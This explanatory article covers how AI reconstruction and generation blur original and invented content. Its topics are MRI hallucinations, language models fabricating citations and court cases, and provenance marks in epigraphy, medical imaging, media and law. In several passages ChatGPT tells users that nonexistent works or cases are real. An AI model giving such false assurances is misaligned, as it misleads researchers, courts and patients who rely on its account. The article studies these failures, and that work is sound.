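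The reviewers asked the companies that sell the tools for published studies and received 93, covering about 12,000 patients. Of these, 94% assessed how good the images looked, and 90% measured signal or contrast relative to noise in large regions. Only 29% clearly included a separate analysis of small lesions. The evidence is therefore strongest on image quality, which a convincing hallucination wouldn't lower.

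In one of the better studies, Altmann and colleagues compared conventional MRI with AI-accelerated MRI in 211 people, 79 of whom had confirmed strokes, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The two kinds of scan were interchangeable on most measures, and readers rated the AI scans higher for image quality and diagnostic confidence. This is good evidence that the faster scans are useful for suspected stroke, where time matters.

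It provides much less evidence about rare errors. Even if the AI scans had hidden none of the 79 strokes, the true rate of hidden strokes could be almost 4%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of cases. If one patient in a thousand has a particular lesion, a study of 211 people has an 81% chance of including no one with it. The network's prior also makes it less likely to reproduce a lesion that rare.

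In a study designed to count small lesions, AI-accelerated scans missed five of the 94 brain metastases (tumours that had spread from elsewhere) in 33 patients. The scans were more likely to miss metastases under 4 millimetres when these also took up little of the contrast dye. The study used an unusual scanning protocol, so the result may not apply to normal practice. Missing a small metastasis could change a patient's treatment if it is the only one, though it may not if there are many.

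*Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, a comparison of conventional and AI-accelerated scans in routine brain and spine imaging, reports no clear case in which the AI version hid disease. Readers judging artefacts did not significantly prefer either kind of scan, although the AI scans sometimes had a distinctive vertical banding. Some staff at the researchers' hospital still favoured using both kinds in the same examination. This saves less time, but it lets the radiologist compare a doubtful spot on both kinds of image.

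That precaution looks sensible given another study that Iagaru and colleagues quote. It tested Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial Siemens tool, on accelerated brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. In two patients, the new artefacts could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed that there were no lesions.

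Iagaru and colleagues cite this study as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 reviewers' conclusion. Part of the disagreement is probably that the study counted artefacts, which can be harmless bands or smudges, while the reviewers were concerned with invented and vanished lesions. The 84.8% figure is therefore not a rate of false diagnoses. But it does weaken the claim that commercial tools have no such problem, especially since the examples that worried the researchers looked like disease.

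### What hospitals keep, and what a later radiologist can check

Hospitals normally archive the finished images and let the scanner overwrite the raw measurements, often within days or weeks. One reason is size. A scan of 30 slices, with 16 receiver coils each taking 640 by 320 measurements per slice, produces nearly 800 megabytes of raw data, while the finished images might take up 6. Raw data formats also differ between manufacturers, and few radiologists have software that can read them.

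When an AI tool is built into the scanner, the radiologist usually has no access to the data that went into the model. Other tools process finished images, so a hospital can keep the original and compare it with the processed version. In both cases, the slower, standard scan is unavailable because the fast scan replaced it.

Keeping the raw data would still be worthwhile in doubtful cases. A later specialist could check whether the archived image agrees with the measurements, or reconstruct it again with a better method. But the data would show only that the two pixels add up to 10, so the specialist could rule out (8, 3) but couldn't tell whether (8, 2) or (5, 5) was right. If a doctor has real doubts, the best check is another scan, taken soon enough that the patient hasn't changed.

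A different problem arises when a radiologist compares archived scans made years apart. In a study of people with multiple sclerosis, AI-accelerated MRI gave an average total brain volume 0.9% lower than standard MRI, and an average volume about 4% higher for the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Brains shrink by around 1% a year in healthy comparison groups and by about 3% in people with Alzheimer's disease. If a hospital switched to the AI tool between two annual scans, a normal loss of 1% could appear as 1.9%. The same switch could hide real shrinkage of the thalamus, even though each image might look good on its own.

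Texture measurements have a similar weakness. Pierce describes an August 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* on radiomics, which turns an image into hundreds of numbers that may help predict how a tumour will behave. AI reconstruction significantly changed some of these numbers and affected how reproducible they were. Pierce concludes that the algorithm becomes part of the measuring system. Anyone who later reads the images or trains a model on the archive therefore needs to know which algorithm made each image, but the label identifying it in the image file may not survive.

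Changing the scan method can make a disease appear to change. In one patient, a standard scan showed several spots in the brain that were probably tiny metastases. On the follow-up scan, which used a commercial AI tool, the spots seemed to have gone. A doctor who had only those two scans might have concluded that the treatment was working. The radiologists ruled out slice position as the cause of the difference, and the next standard scan showed that the spots were still there.

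## How does a citation to a work that does not exist become part of the literature?

A citation to a work that does not exist, which librarians call a ghost reference, can become part of the literature because some search engines build their records partly from the reference lists of published papers. A search will usually show whether a cited work exists, but once an invented citation is in print, it can create a search record that later seems to confirm it. People created ghost references long before language models existed, but models produce them faster and make them fit the topic better.

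### How a model completes a reference

When a language model writes a reference from memory, it has to supply authors, a title, a journal, a year and often a DOI, the code that identifies a publication online. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) examines an AI-generated reference to a 2022 review of single-session treatments for mental health problems. The review was never written, but each part of the reference is a sensible guess. The first author is a real researcher who has published on such treatments for teenagers, and the two co-authors have written papers with that researcher. The journal is real, the volume number is plausible for 2022, and the DOI begins like the journal's other DOIs.

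In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured which parts of a reference language models get wrong. They had nine openly available models produce 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics. When asked for 15 references at a time, the models got the authors right in less than 14% of cases, while most got the title right in 20% to 40%. Even the best model got every part right only 8% of the time. The first two references in a list were the most accurate, probably because a model can reliably recall only a few works on a topic.

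Fabricated references often combine pieces of real publications. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls these "chimeric" references and found one for a method called ContrastiveMix. The real paper is about information retrieval, but the reference listed different authors and presented it as a paper about understanding speech. Another reference had an invented author list and an altered title but the correct preprint number. Anyone who looked up the number would have found a real paper and might have concluded that the reference was correct.

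Models invent more references where they have had less material to learn from. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models in four fields and could not confirm 26.6% of their references on AI and language processing, compared with 50.1% in structural engineering. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for classic work. These rates overstate invention, since Naser thought 58.3% of the unconfirmed references were probably real works that narrowly failed a strict matching test. With a looser test, the models' failure rates ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%. Most of the models were small, and none had to search the web, so the rates are a poor guide to how often the best current systems invent references.

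When several models name the same work, it probably exists. In Naser's test, 16.5% of titles given by a single model matched a real publication, against 95.6% of titles given by three or more. In the multiple-choice tests, by contrast, models that were wrong often chose the same wrong answer. A model can make up a title in so many ways that two models seldom invent the same one. Agreement between models would be weaker evidence for a ghost reference that had already spread across the web.

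### Counting invented references in published work

Tests like these can't measure how many invented references reach readers, because authors and editors catch some of them. To find those that were missed, Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers that have not yet been peer reviewed: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

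A title that software can't find may still belong to a real work. İlter reported in January 2026 that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files and published a correction in November. Software had garbled many real identifiers while reading PDFs. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%, and 11 of the 13 were in two papers.

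Zhao and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. Their software had always failed to match some titles, for reasons such as formatting errors or publications missing from the indexes. The failure rate was fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose, and they counted only the rise as invented titles. If 1.0% of titles had failed before and 1.4% failed later, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented, without identifying which ones.

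By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN were invented. If those trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. That figure would be too high if ordinary matching failures also became more common. It could also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar consistently showed that several papers had cited it. They would therefore have missed an invented reference that enough papers had repeated.

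Most of the affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones. On arXiv, the last-named authors on affected papers, who in many fields are the senior ones, had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27.4%. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references. Newcomers know the literature less well, so they are probably less likely to notice a false reference, and a small team has fewer people to check the list.

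The invented works tend to credit well-known researchers. When a name on an invented arXiv reference matched a real person, that person had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers credited on comparable real references. The name was also somewhat more likely to be male. This would be expected if models fill gaps with names that appear often in their training data. Many of the other names seem to match no real person, or at least no one who works on the topic.

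Existing checks stopped only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. Still, invented references were 4.5 times as frequent in the manuscripts the moderators rejected as in those they accepted. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into their published versions, where 85.3% of the invented references remained. But that figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected. The head of Grounded AI, which sells reference checks to publishers, told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. If so, publishers stop more invented references than the bioRxiv figure suggests.

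### Why two audits disagree

Maxim Topaz and colleagues published a second large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central's open-access papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. This rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026.

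Both audits found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, but their estimated rates differ greatly. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports Topaz and colleagues' rate for the end of 2025, which was 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The average paper had about 39 references that they could check, so the rate was roughly 1.3 per 10,000 references checked. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is about 20 times as high, at 27 per 10,000 references.

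The most likely explanation is that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number the PubMed database gives each biomedical paper it lists, and excluded the other 23%. A work that doesn't exist has no such number, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that most fakes are therefore among the excluded references, and suspected that publishers' matching software had attached wrong numbers to many of the fakes the audit did find.

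A rough calculation supports the reader. Suppose Zhao and colleagues are right that 27 of every 10,000 references are invented. About 7,700 of the 10,000 would have an identifier, and at Topaz and colleagues' rate only one of those would be fabricated. The other 26 would be among the 2,300 without an identifier, or about 1.1% of that group. That is believable because it is lower than the rate on SSRN. The exclusion could therefore explain the whole gap, but someone would have to check the excluded references to be sure.

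The definitions also differ. Topaz and colleagues checked whether each suspicious reference was fabricated, using a series of filters to remove doubtful cases. About 91% of the references their system labelled as fabricated were, but Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not measure how many fabrications the system missed. Zhao and colleagues did not have to judge individual references, but their count includes anything that made titles harder to match after 2022. Topaz and colleagues' figure is best read as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' as an uncertain estimate of the total.

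Smaller studies with manual checks suggest that the true number is well above the minimum. Naddaf and Quill describe how *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI analysed more than 4,000 publications from 2025. Reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found at least one invalid reference in 65 of them, or about 1.6% of the whole sample. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues report that about 2% of some 3,200 papers, mostly on AI in education, had at least one reference they could not verify. Topaz and colleagues' figure for 2025 is about 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different fields and a work that cannot be verified may still exist.

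None of these audits can prove that a model wrote a particular reference. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, point out that Topaz and colleagues also list deliberate manipulation and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or poor-quality papers) as possible sources. But models are probably behind most of the increase, because its timing fits AI use and Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in papers whose abstracts read more like AI writing.

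### How a ghost reference gains a record

An invented reference does limited harm if it stays in one paper's reference list. It can gain standing in four steps:

1. A journal or preprint server publishes a paper that cites the non-existent work.
2. Google Scholar reads the paper's reference list, can't match the work to anything in its index and creates an entry for it, marked "[CITATION]".
3. Another author finds the entry, or sees the reference in the first paper, and cites the work too. The entry then shows two citations.
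4. Someone who doubts the reference looks it up, finds an entry with several citations and concludes that the work exists.

The second step had a good purpose. Google Scholar explained on a 2008 help page that these entries were for articles that other scholars had cited but that it had not found online. Much scholarly literature was still available only on paper, and a bare entry at least told readers that a work existed. But the system can't tell whether a cited book is missing online because nobody has scanned it or because it doesn't exist.

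*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a ghost reference that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the work, it replied that the work existed and gave as its source a web page from a journal that had only cited it. A paid version sometimes identified the reference as fake because it found a social media post in which the supposed authors had exposed it, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

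The entries can also spread to other systems. Tay explains that some journal platforms automatically add a library link to every reference. Even if the cited work doesn't exist, the link can open what looks like an ordinary catalogue record, with a button for requesting a copy. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two other large indexes, do not appear to create entries for works they can't match. But their matching software can attach a garbled reference to a real paper with a similar title, which wrongly adds to that paper's citation count.

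The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned of a false reference through a similar match in early 2026, when Google Scholar notified him that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. Cabanac studies fabricated papers, not dentistry, and he didn't recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that the team had inadvertently added it while drafting. The journal corrected the reference after Cabanac reported it.

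The same author said that the team had independently reviewed and verified the references that ChatGPT suggested, so an author's assurance is not enough to show that a reference is real. The discovery depended partly on luck, because Google Scholar linked the false reference to a living researcher who read the notification and happened to be an expert on fake papers. Google Scholar would have had nobody to notify if the reference's authors had been invented.

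The third step is the hardest to measure. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a cited conference paper that does not exist but has an entry in Google Scholar, and suggests that authors may pick up such references in good faith. A press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of Topaz's co-authors works, reports that other articles have already cited some of the fabricated works. Some of the works also appear in systematic reviews, which combine the evidence on a medical question and help shape treatment guidelines. But when two papers cite the same nonexistent work, the reference may not have come from Google Scholar. The second author may have copied the first paper's reference list, or a model with web search may have found the reference on a web page. Researchers know that these entries are becoming more common, but they don't know how often the entries mislead anyone.

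A failed search can also mislead. Another reader of Retraction Watch's article clicked the Google Scholar links for the ten references in Topaz and colleagues' own letter, and two returned no match. The same reader noticed that the letter formally cited one of the papers it criticised, which gave that paper its first citation.

### Ghost references before AI

The nonexistent paper with 43 citations may predate ChatGPT. Some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before such tools were in wide use. Tay suspects ordinary human error, such as confusing two similar papers, but the citing papers are so poor that their dates may be wrong too.

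In a better-documented case, the publisher Elsevier made up an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" to show authors how to format a reference. By 2017, nearly 400 papers in the Web of Science citation index had cited it. Most were conference papers, and their authors had probably started from Elsevier's template and forgotten to delete the sample.

Authors have also long copied references from one another. In 2003 Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury studied a physics paper with about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared 78 times, whereas people working from the original would mostly have made different mistakes. They concluded that most citing authors had copied the reference from someone else's list, and estimated that only about 20% had read the original. The estimate is weaker than the conclusion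 about copying, since a person can read a paper and still copy its reference from another list.

These older errors were usually accidents that pointed to a real work or to nothing in particular. A model, by contrast, writes a reference to suit the claim it is meant to support. CIDRAP describes a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors, so a reader would think there was a substantial body of research on the procedure.

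Not every invented reference misleads readers this badly. Many support background statements that are true anyway, and the dental paper's author said that the false reference to Cabanac did not affect the paper's conclusions. Zhao and colleagues think that citing real papers for claims those papers don't make is a more common problem and harder to detect.

### Invented cases in court decisions

Lawyers have submitted many documents that cite non-existent cases. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit in which a lawyer used ChatGPT for research in 2023. When the lawyer asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases contained it. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge fined the lawyers who had cited them.

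An invented case is more serious when a judge relies on it, because the decision binds the parties and other courts may follow it. In 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, in which a trial judge had refused the wife's request to reopen the divorce. The judge's order relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, as lawyers often do for busy courts, and the judge had signed it. When the wife appealed, the same lawyer filed a brief with 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court cancelled the order and penalised the lawyer. It suspected that AI had produced the citations but could not confirm this.

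A tax tribunal in Bengaluru, India, cited several non-existent court judgments in a December 2024 decision, which it soon withdrew. In July 2025, Julien Neals, a US federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit. The opinion attributed quotations to real cases that did not contain them, and it misreported how some of those cases had ended. Neals later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT. Lawyers in a similar lawsuit had already cited the opinion to support their case.

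Courts have a protection that journals lack, because the losing side has a strong reason to look up every case cited in a decision, and published cases are easy to look up. In Georgia, the wife pointed out the nonexistent cases. But this protection fails when the losing side has no lawyer or can't afford to appeal, so there are probably other such decisions that haven't been discovered.

### Requests for documents that never existed

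People send archives and libraries requests based on invented references. In 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross warned researchers that AI chatbots were making up references to archival documents, including catalogue numbers. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia estimated in *Scientific American* that ChatGPT had generated about 15% of the reference questions the library received by email. Some of these were requests for published works or unique historical documents that do not exist.

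Dataconomy reports that research librarians spend up to 15% of their working hours on requests for non-existent records. This may be a garbled version of Falls's estimate, which was for the share of emailed questions, not staff time. Neither figure was measured across many institutions.

A reference to an archival document is harder to check than a reference to a journal article. If a journal's 2022 volume has no such article on the pages given, the reference is false. But a letter may exist in only one copy, and many archives have boxes that nobody has catalogued item by item, so a document's absence from the catalogue proves little. If a historian cited an invented letter as being in a real box, a sceptical reader would have to visit the archive or ask an archivist there to go through the box.

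## Do marks that separate the original from the reconstruction survive?

A mark that separates original text from reconstruction usually survives in the edition where an editor first made it, but often disappears when someone quotes, searches, translates or converts that edition. Editors of Greek and Latin inscriptions and papyri still use a common, fairly well-designed set of signs that scholars agreed on in 1931 at Leiden in the Netherlands.

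Suppose the invented gravestone that ends in "-doros" also has a damaged second word, the father's name. With the Greek letters changed to Latin ones, an editor might print:

`[Dio]doroṣ Me[- - -]`

Unmarked letters are clear on the stone. The dot under the "s" means that something is visible, but not enough to identify the letter. The editor supplied "Dio" where the stone has broken off. The dashes mark an unknown number of missing letters for which the editor proposes nothing.

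*Conventions in Editing* (Dow 1969), a guide to the Leiden system, told editors to judge each damaged letter in isolation. If a worn circle could be either of two Greek letters, the editor marks it with a dot, even when only one of them would make a word. This rule keeps the editor's expectations from influencing the mark, but editors haven't always followed it. *Text and Context in Transcribing Papyri* (Youtie 1966) said the dot represents the editor's "state of mind". The Association Internationale de Papyrologues' *Guidelines for editing papyri* acknowledges that editors still apply the Leiden system differently.

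Digital editions often use EpiDoc, a standard for labelling parts of an ancient text with tags that software can read. The same line in EpiDoc is:

```
<supplied reason="lost" cert="low">Dio</supplied>doro<unclear>s</unclear>
Me<gap reason="lost" extent="unknown" unit="character"/>
```

The "supplied" tag gives the reason for the restoration and can add a degree of certainty. Tupman and Bodard (2026), in *Editorial restoration*, show that software can print low certainty as a question mark inside the brackets, as in "[Dio(?)]". Only one of their examples includes a degree of certainty, so an editor can easily leave it out. EpiDoc's *Ambiguous Characters with Alternatives Offered* (2025) explains how to list several readings of one damaged letter, with an example that lists seven. The Leiden system has no standard sign for such a list.

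EpiDoc is a version of a general standard from the Text Encoding Initiative (TEI). TEI also provides fields for the person responsible for a reading and the evidence behind it. Its tag for unclear passages can record a reason, and the sample reasons include "background noise" and "passing truck", so the same tag could mark a patient's inaudible answer about allergies.

### What may stand inside the brackets

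Square brackets show which letters are missing, but not how sure the editor is of the replacement. Dow describes two opposing views of what to print inside them. Johannes Kirchner generally printed only restorations that seemed certain. Benjamin Meritt argued in 1940 that editors should also print conjectures, because a continuous text makes an interpretation easier to follow and readers can tell from the brackets which letters are restored. Meritt's ally Malcolm McGregor conceded that epigraphists were at fault when they treated their own tentative restorations as a proven basis for history.

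One of Meritt's examples was an Athenian list of payments by allied cities in 443/2 BC. Meritt and colleagues restored 18 lines of it, including the cities and amounts, although no letter or numeral of those lines survives. Dow thought the cities probably did pay that year, as they had in others, but a drought or an epidemic could have changed the sums. Brackets mark a restored payment in the same way as a restored routine formula, even though a wrong payment adds an event to history and a wrong formula does historians little harm.

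Dow also found a name that an editor had apparently invented by accident. A juror's ticket from Athens had a broken word beginning "Erch-", which could be either the man's home district or his father's name. Kirchner had left it unrestored. An index of names from other inscriptions listed "[Er]chimenes", which would have supported reading the word as the father's name. Dow searched reference books and found no evidence that any Greek had that name. A paper impression of the inscription that the index entry came from then showed that an earlier editor had misread a surviving letter, and that the name was probably Alkimenes. The ticket therefore gave the man's district.

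The index had kept the brackets around "Er", so by Meritt's standard the editor had done nothing wrong. But readers couldn't tell from the brackets that the name was a guess with no parallel, and Dow had to do research that the editor should have done.

Dow proposed adding a small raised question mark to the brackets around probable restorations. Restorations beyond reasonable doubt would have brackets alone, and looser suggestions would go in the commentary. Dow expected some editors to object that question marks made a text ugly. The proposal would suit AI restorations well, since a model's first suggestion is often probable but seldom certain.

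### Bracket blindness

Brackets also fail when readers stop noticing them. The philosopher Voula Tsouna credits David Sedley with the term "bracket blindness" for overlooking the brackets around a restoration and then building an interpretation on little or no evidence (2007 book, quoted in Kalosyni 2024, *Discussion on Philodemus Fragments*). Later readers of Draco's law did much the same with Köhler's supplement.

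The mark can also be lost when a text is quoted. In 1909 an encyclopedia article by J. Oehler quoted two Athenian inscriptions as evidence that the overseers of the courts had been elected. Dow points out that the word for "elected" was a restoration except for its last letter, and that Oehler had left out the brackets that marked this. Oehler also cited in support an editor who had explicitly rejected the restoration. Dow thought that the overseers probably were elected, but Oehler's readers would have thought there was specific evidence for this when there was none.

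Philodemus was a philosopher whose works survive mainly in the burnt scrolls from Herculaneum. Tsouna's translations of him have brackets where a passage is heavily restored, but none around supplements in which Tsouna had a high degree of confidence. Leaving these brackets out makes the translations much easier to read, but a reader can't tell a surviving word from a restored one without going back to the Greek.

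### When only a machine has read the ink

The Leiden signs are meant for editors who can look at the original, but some rolled Herculaneum scrolls are too fragile to open. Researchers scan them with X-rays, trace the rolled sheet in the scan and flatten it digitally. A model then predicts where there is ink, and an editor reads letters in the resulting picture.

Brusuelas (2021), in *Scholarly Editing and AI*, proposed that editions mark text produced with AI by printing three identifiers beside each column: one for the scan, one for the segment of the sheet and one for the AI model. Different scans and models may contribute to a single column, so a reader who doubts a line needs to know which ones produced it. Brusuelas added that editors had long neglected this kind of record, since those who relied on special photography seldom noted the wavelengths or image settings they used.

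In the first long text from an unopened Herculaneum scroll, some marks appeared or disappeared depending on the AI model used. *The final columns of PHerc.Paris. 4 revealed through virtual unwrapping* (Nicolardi, Delattre and colleagues, 2024) compares two generations of AI images of the same passages. In the older images, a tick before one letter looked like punctuation, and a curved stroke under another looked like a scribe's correction. Neither mark appeared in the newer images. The researchers could not yet decide about a wavy stroke through a third letter. The newer images also added a possible letter in the blank space between two columns, which the researchers left out of their transcription.

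These false strokes are less dangerous than a language model's guesses because the ink models had not learned what letters look like. They examined areas too small to hold a whole letter, so they could add a false stroke but had no tendency to complete a word. In *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*, Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues scanned the same scroll at higher resolution and could see ink directly in the scan. The ink confirmed the earlier reading, which is good evidence that the models were mostly right. This check was much more independent than comparing the older and newer AI images, which both came from one 2019 scan.

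For another scroll, P.Herc. 1667, Angelotti and colleagues had eight papyrologists produce the transcription. They accepted a reading only if it lay on a well-traced part of the sheet, the letters looked the same in repeated images, and the reviewers agreed. The edition prints the result with ordinary brackets and dots, so a dot can mean either that a real stroke is hard to identify or that the stroke may not be ink. Letters without a dot are printed exactly like letters that an editor has seen on an open papyrus.

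The article explains its methods in detail, and a reviewer can trace any point in the flattened picture back to its position in the scan. The Vesuvius Challenge, the project behind this work, also keeps a public list of scans and segments for each scroll. But when someone copies a line of Greek into a dictionary or a database, none of this information goes with it. Brusuelas's identifiers would at least give that person something short to copy with the line.

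### Where the marks disappear

Ordinary copying can destroy the Leiden signs. The Ashmolean Museum's *Epigraphic conventions* lists angle brackets for letters an editor has added, curly brackets for letters the editor has removed and round brackets for abbreviations the editor has written out. In the searchable text of an online scan of Dow's guide to the signs, the table of contents has round brackets for all three. The page images show the correct signs, but anyone who copies the text gets the wrong ones.

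A sign can also survive but change its meaning. Dow notes that for most of the century before the Leiden agreement, angle brackets in editions of Greek inscriptions marked letters to be deleted. Afterwards they usually marked letters the editor had added. A database that combines old and new editions without converting the signs will therefore use the same brackets for both deletions and additions.

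Plain-text export can lose the dots that mark doubtful letters. Computers often store the dot under a Greek letter as a separate character, in the same class as accents. A program that removes accents to make Greek easier to search will usually remove the dots too, which makes the doubtful letters look certain.

Ignoring brackets makes search software more useful, since someone looking for Diodoros will also want to find "[Dio]doros". This does no harm if the results display the bracketed text, but a historian who counts the matches, or downloads the simplified text behind the search, counts restorations as observations. EpiDoc files are safer because the tags can stay in the file whatever appears on the screen. However, EpiDoc (2025) explains that one file can produce different views through different display settings, so a website can leave out doubts that the editor recorded.

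Translators have to drop some marks because the letters of a translation don't correspond to those of the original. When Angelotti and colleagues found the title of a third scroll, three letters of the author's name were missing and two more were doubtful. They translate the title as "Philodemus, On Gods, Book 8", with no marks. The restoration is very likely right, since Philodemus is by far the best-attested author in that library. Their translation of P.Herc. 1667 does mark some conjectures, with brackets and question marks.

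Data cleaning deliberately removes these marks, as it did when edited inscriptions became training text for the Ithaca model. The original editions still have the marks, but the model can't learn from the cleaned text which parts are reconstructed.

A screenshot of a printed line keeps its brackets and dots but loses any tags stored behind it, the reverse of what happens in plain-text export. A record that people will copy in several ways therefore needs both a visible mark and one that software can read.

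### Marks in medical images

Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, which attaches data fields to each image. One field labels the image as "original" or "derived". Under the standard, a derived image is one that software has made from the pixels of another image, so a network that sharpens a finished scan should produce a derived image. But a network inside the scanner that builds the image directly from the measurements can produce an "original" image, even though the network has supplied some of the content.

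Other DICOM fields can describe the processing, name the equipment and software, or flag artificial content, but they normally apply to a whole image or series. DICOM also lets software outline particular pixels, but that would not help much with a fast MRI scan, because each missing measurement affects the whole image. A useful mark would record which measurements the scanner took and which algorithm filled in the rest.

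Hospital staff and machines don't always fill in the fields correctly. In 2002 Mark Güld and colleagues checked the body-part field on images from a German hospital and found it wrong in about 15% of cases. The study is old and concerned a different field, but it is a reason not to assume that a label is right just because the standard has a field for it.

Marks can also be lost when hospitals follow privacy rules and remove anything that could identify the patient before sharing scans for research. DICOM's basic procedure for this also deletes the free-text description of how software processed the image, along with the private fields in which manufacturers often store such details. Unless hospitals choose options that keep more, the people who train the next model receive the scans without the information they would need to exclude AI reconstructions. There seem to be no published figures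 on how often this happens.

### Marks in photographs, video and catalogues

Content credentials are a newer kind of mark from C2PA, a group of technology and media companies. A credential is a digitally signed record attached to a file. It can list the software that made or edited the file and the earlier files that went into it, and the signature reveals later tampering. The standard lets an editing program record which area of a picture it changed but does not require this, so the credential often covers the whole file.

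Content credentials are easy to lose. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a content credential to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, in a description they had to open. The news site Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos that year and found that platforms had labelled only about 30% of them. A screenshot also produces a new file with no credential, so a missing credential is no evidence that a picture is authentic.

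A valid signature can be misleading too. In 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for its signing service after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image that the camera had not taken. The signature proved only that the file had come out of the camera.

The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, has a simpler field for an image's source. Its fixed labels include ones for digital camera photographs, images made entirely by a trained model, and composites that contain AI-made parts. In 2025 the IPTC added fields for the AI system and its version. The source label usually describes the whole picture, so when Meta used such data to label posts "Made with AI" in 2024, photographers complained that they got the label for minor retouching. Meta changed it to the vaguer "AI info". A historian would learn little from either label about whether one face in a crowd is real.

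Library catalogues have a more precise mark. MARC, the standard format for catalogue records, includes a field for the origin of metadata, which a cataloguing program can link to a single entry, such as a subject heading. The field can record the process that produced the entry, a confidence value, the date and the responsible institution. The German National Library uses it for subject headings assigned by software. Another library that imports the record may still discard the field or not show it to readers, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

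Google Scholar's "[CITATION]" label is also a mark, but it doesn't help people who don't know what it means. Oehler's readers similarly mistook a restored word for an original one.

### What the law requires

California has unusually detailed rules for police reports written partly or wholly with AI. *Penal Code section 13663*, as published by Public.Law, requires these reports to name every AI program used and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign the report. The governor approved the law on October 10, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

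That statement marks the whole report and would be of little use on its own. If most officers in a department use the software, nearly every report will carry the same sentence, and readers will probably learn to skip it. The more useful rule requires police to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* defines the first draft as the initial text that AI produced on its own. The digital rights group EFF points out that a judge or defence lawyer can compare the two versions to see which parts the officer wrote.

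Sources differ on which drafts police must keep. *SB 524 creates recordkeeping requirements for AI assisted police reports*, from the law firm LCW, tells clients to retain all drafts, whereas a California State Senate press release mentions only the first. Keeping all of them is safer because it shows when a change was made and by whom. LCW adds that the software must log who used it, who edited the report and which video footage it drew on. It also says that an AI draft does not count as the officer's own statement.

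Together, these rules give a lawyer the AI's wording, the officer's changes and the recording, which is most of what is needed to check a disputed sentence. Many patients have less, because the clinic has deleted the audio. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association says in the Senate's press release that "too often, police narratives become the default truth". The law can't prevent that if nobody compares the drafts. Comparing them also doesn't show whether an officer left a sentence alone because it was accurate or because it sounded right.

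The European Union's AI Act covers far more material but in less detail. It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. This duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems, and an amendment gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026. The duty does not apply when a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's material. It is unclear whether this exempts a tool that proposes letters for an inscription.

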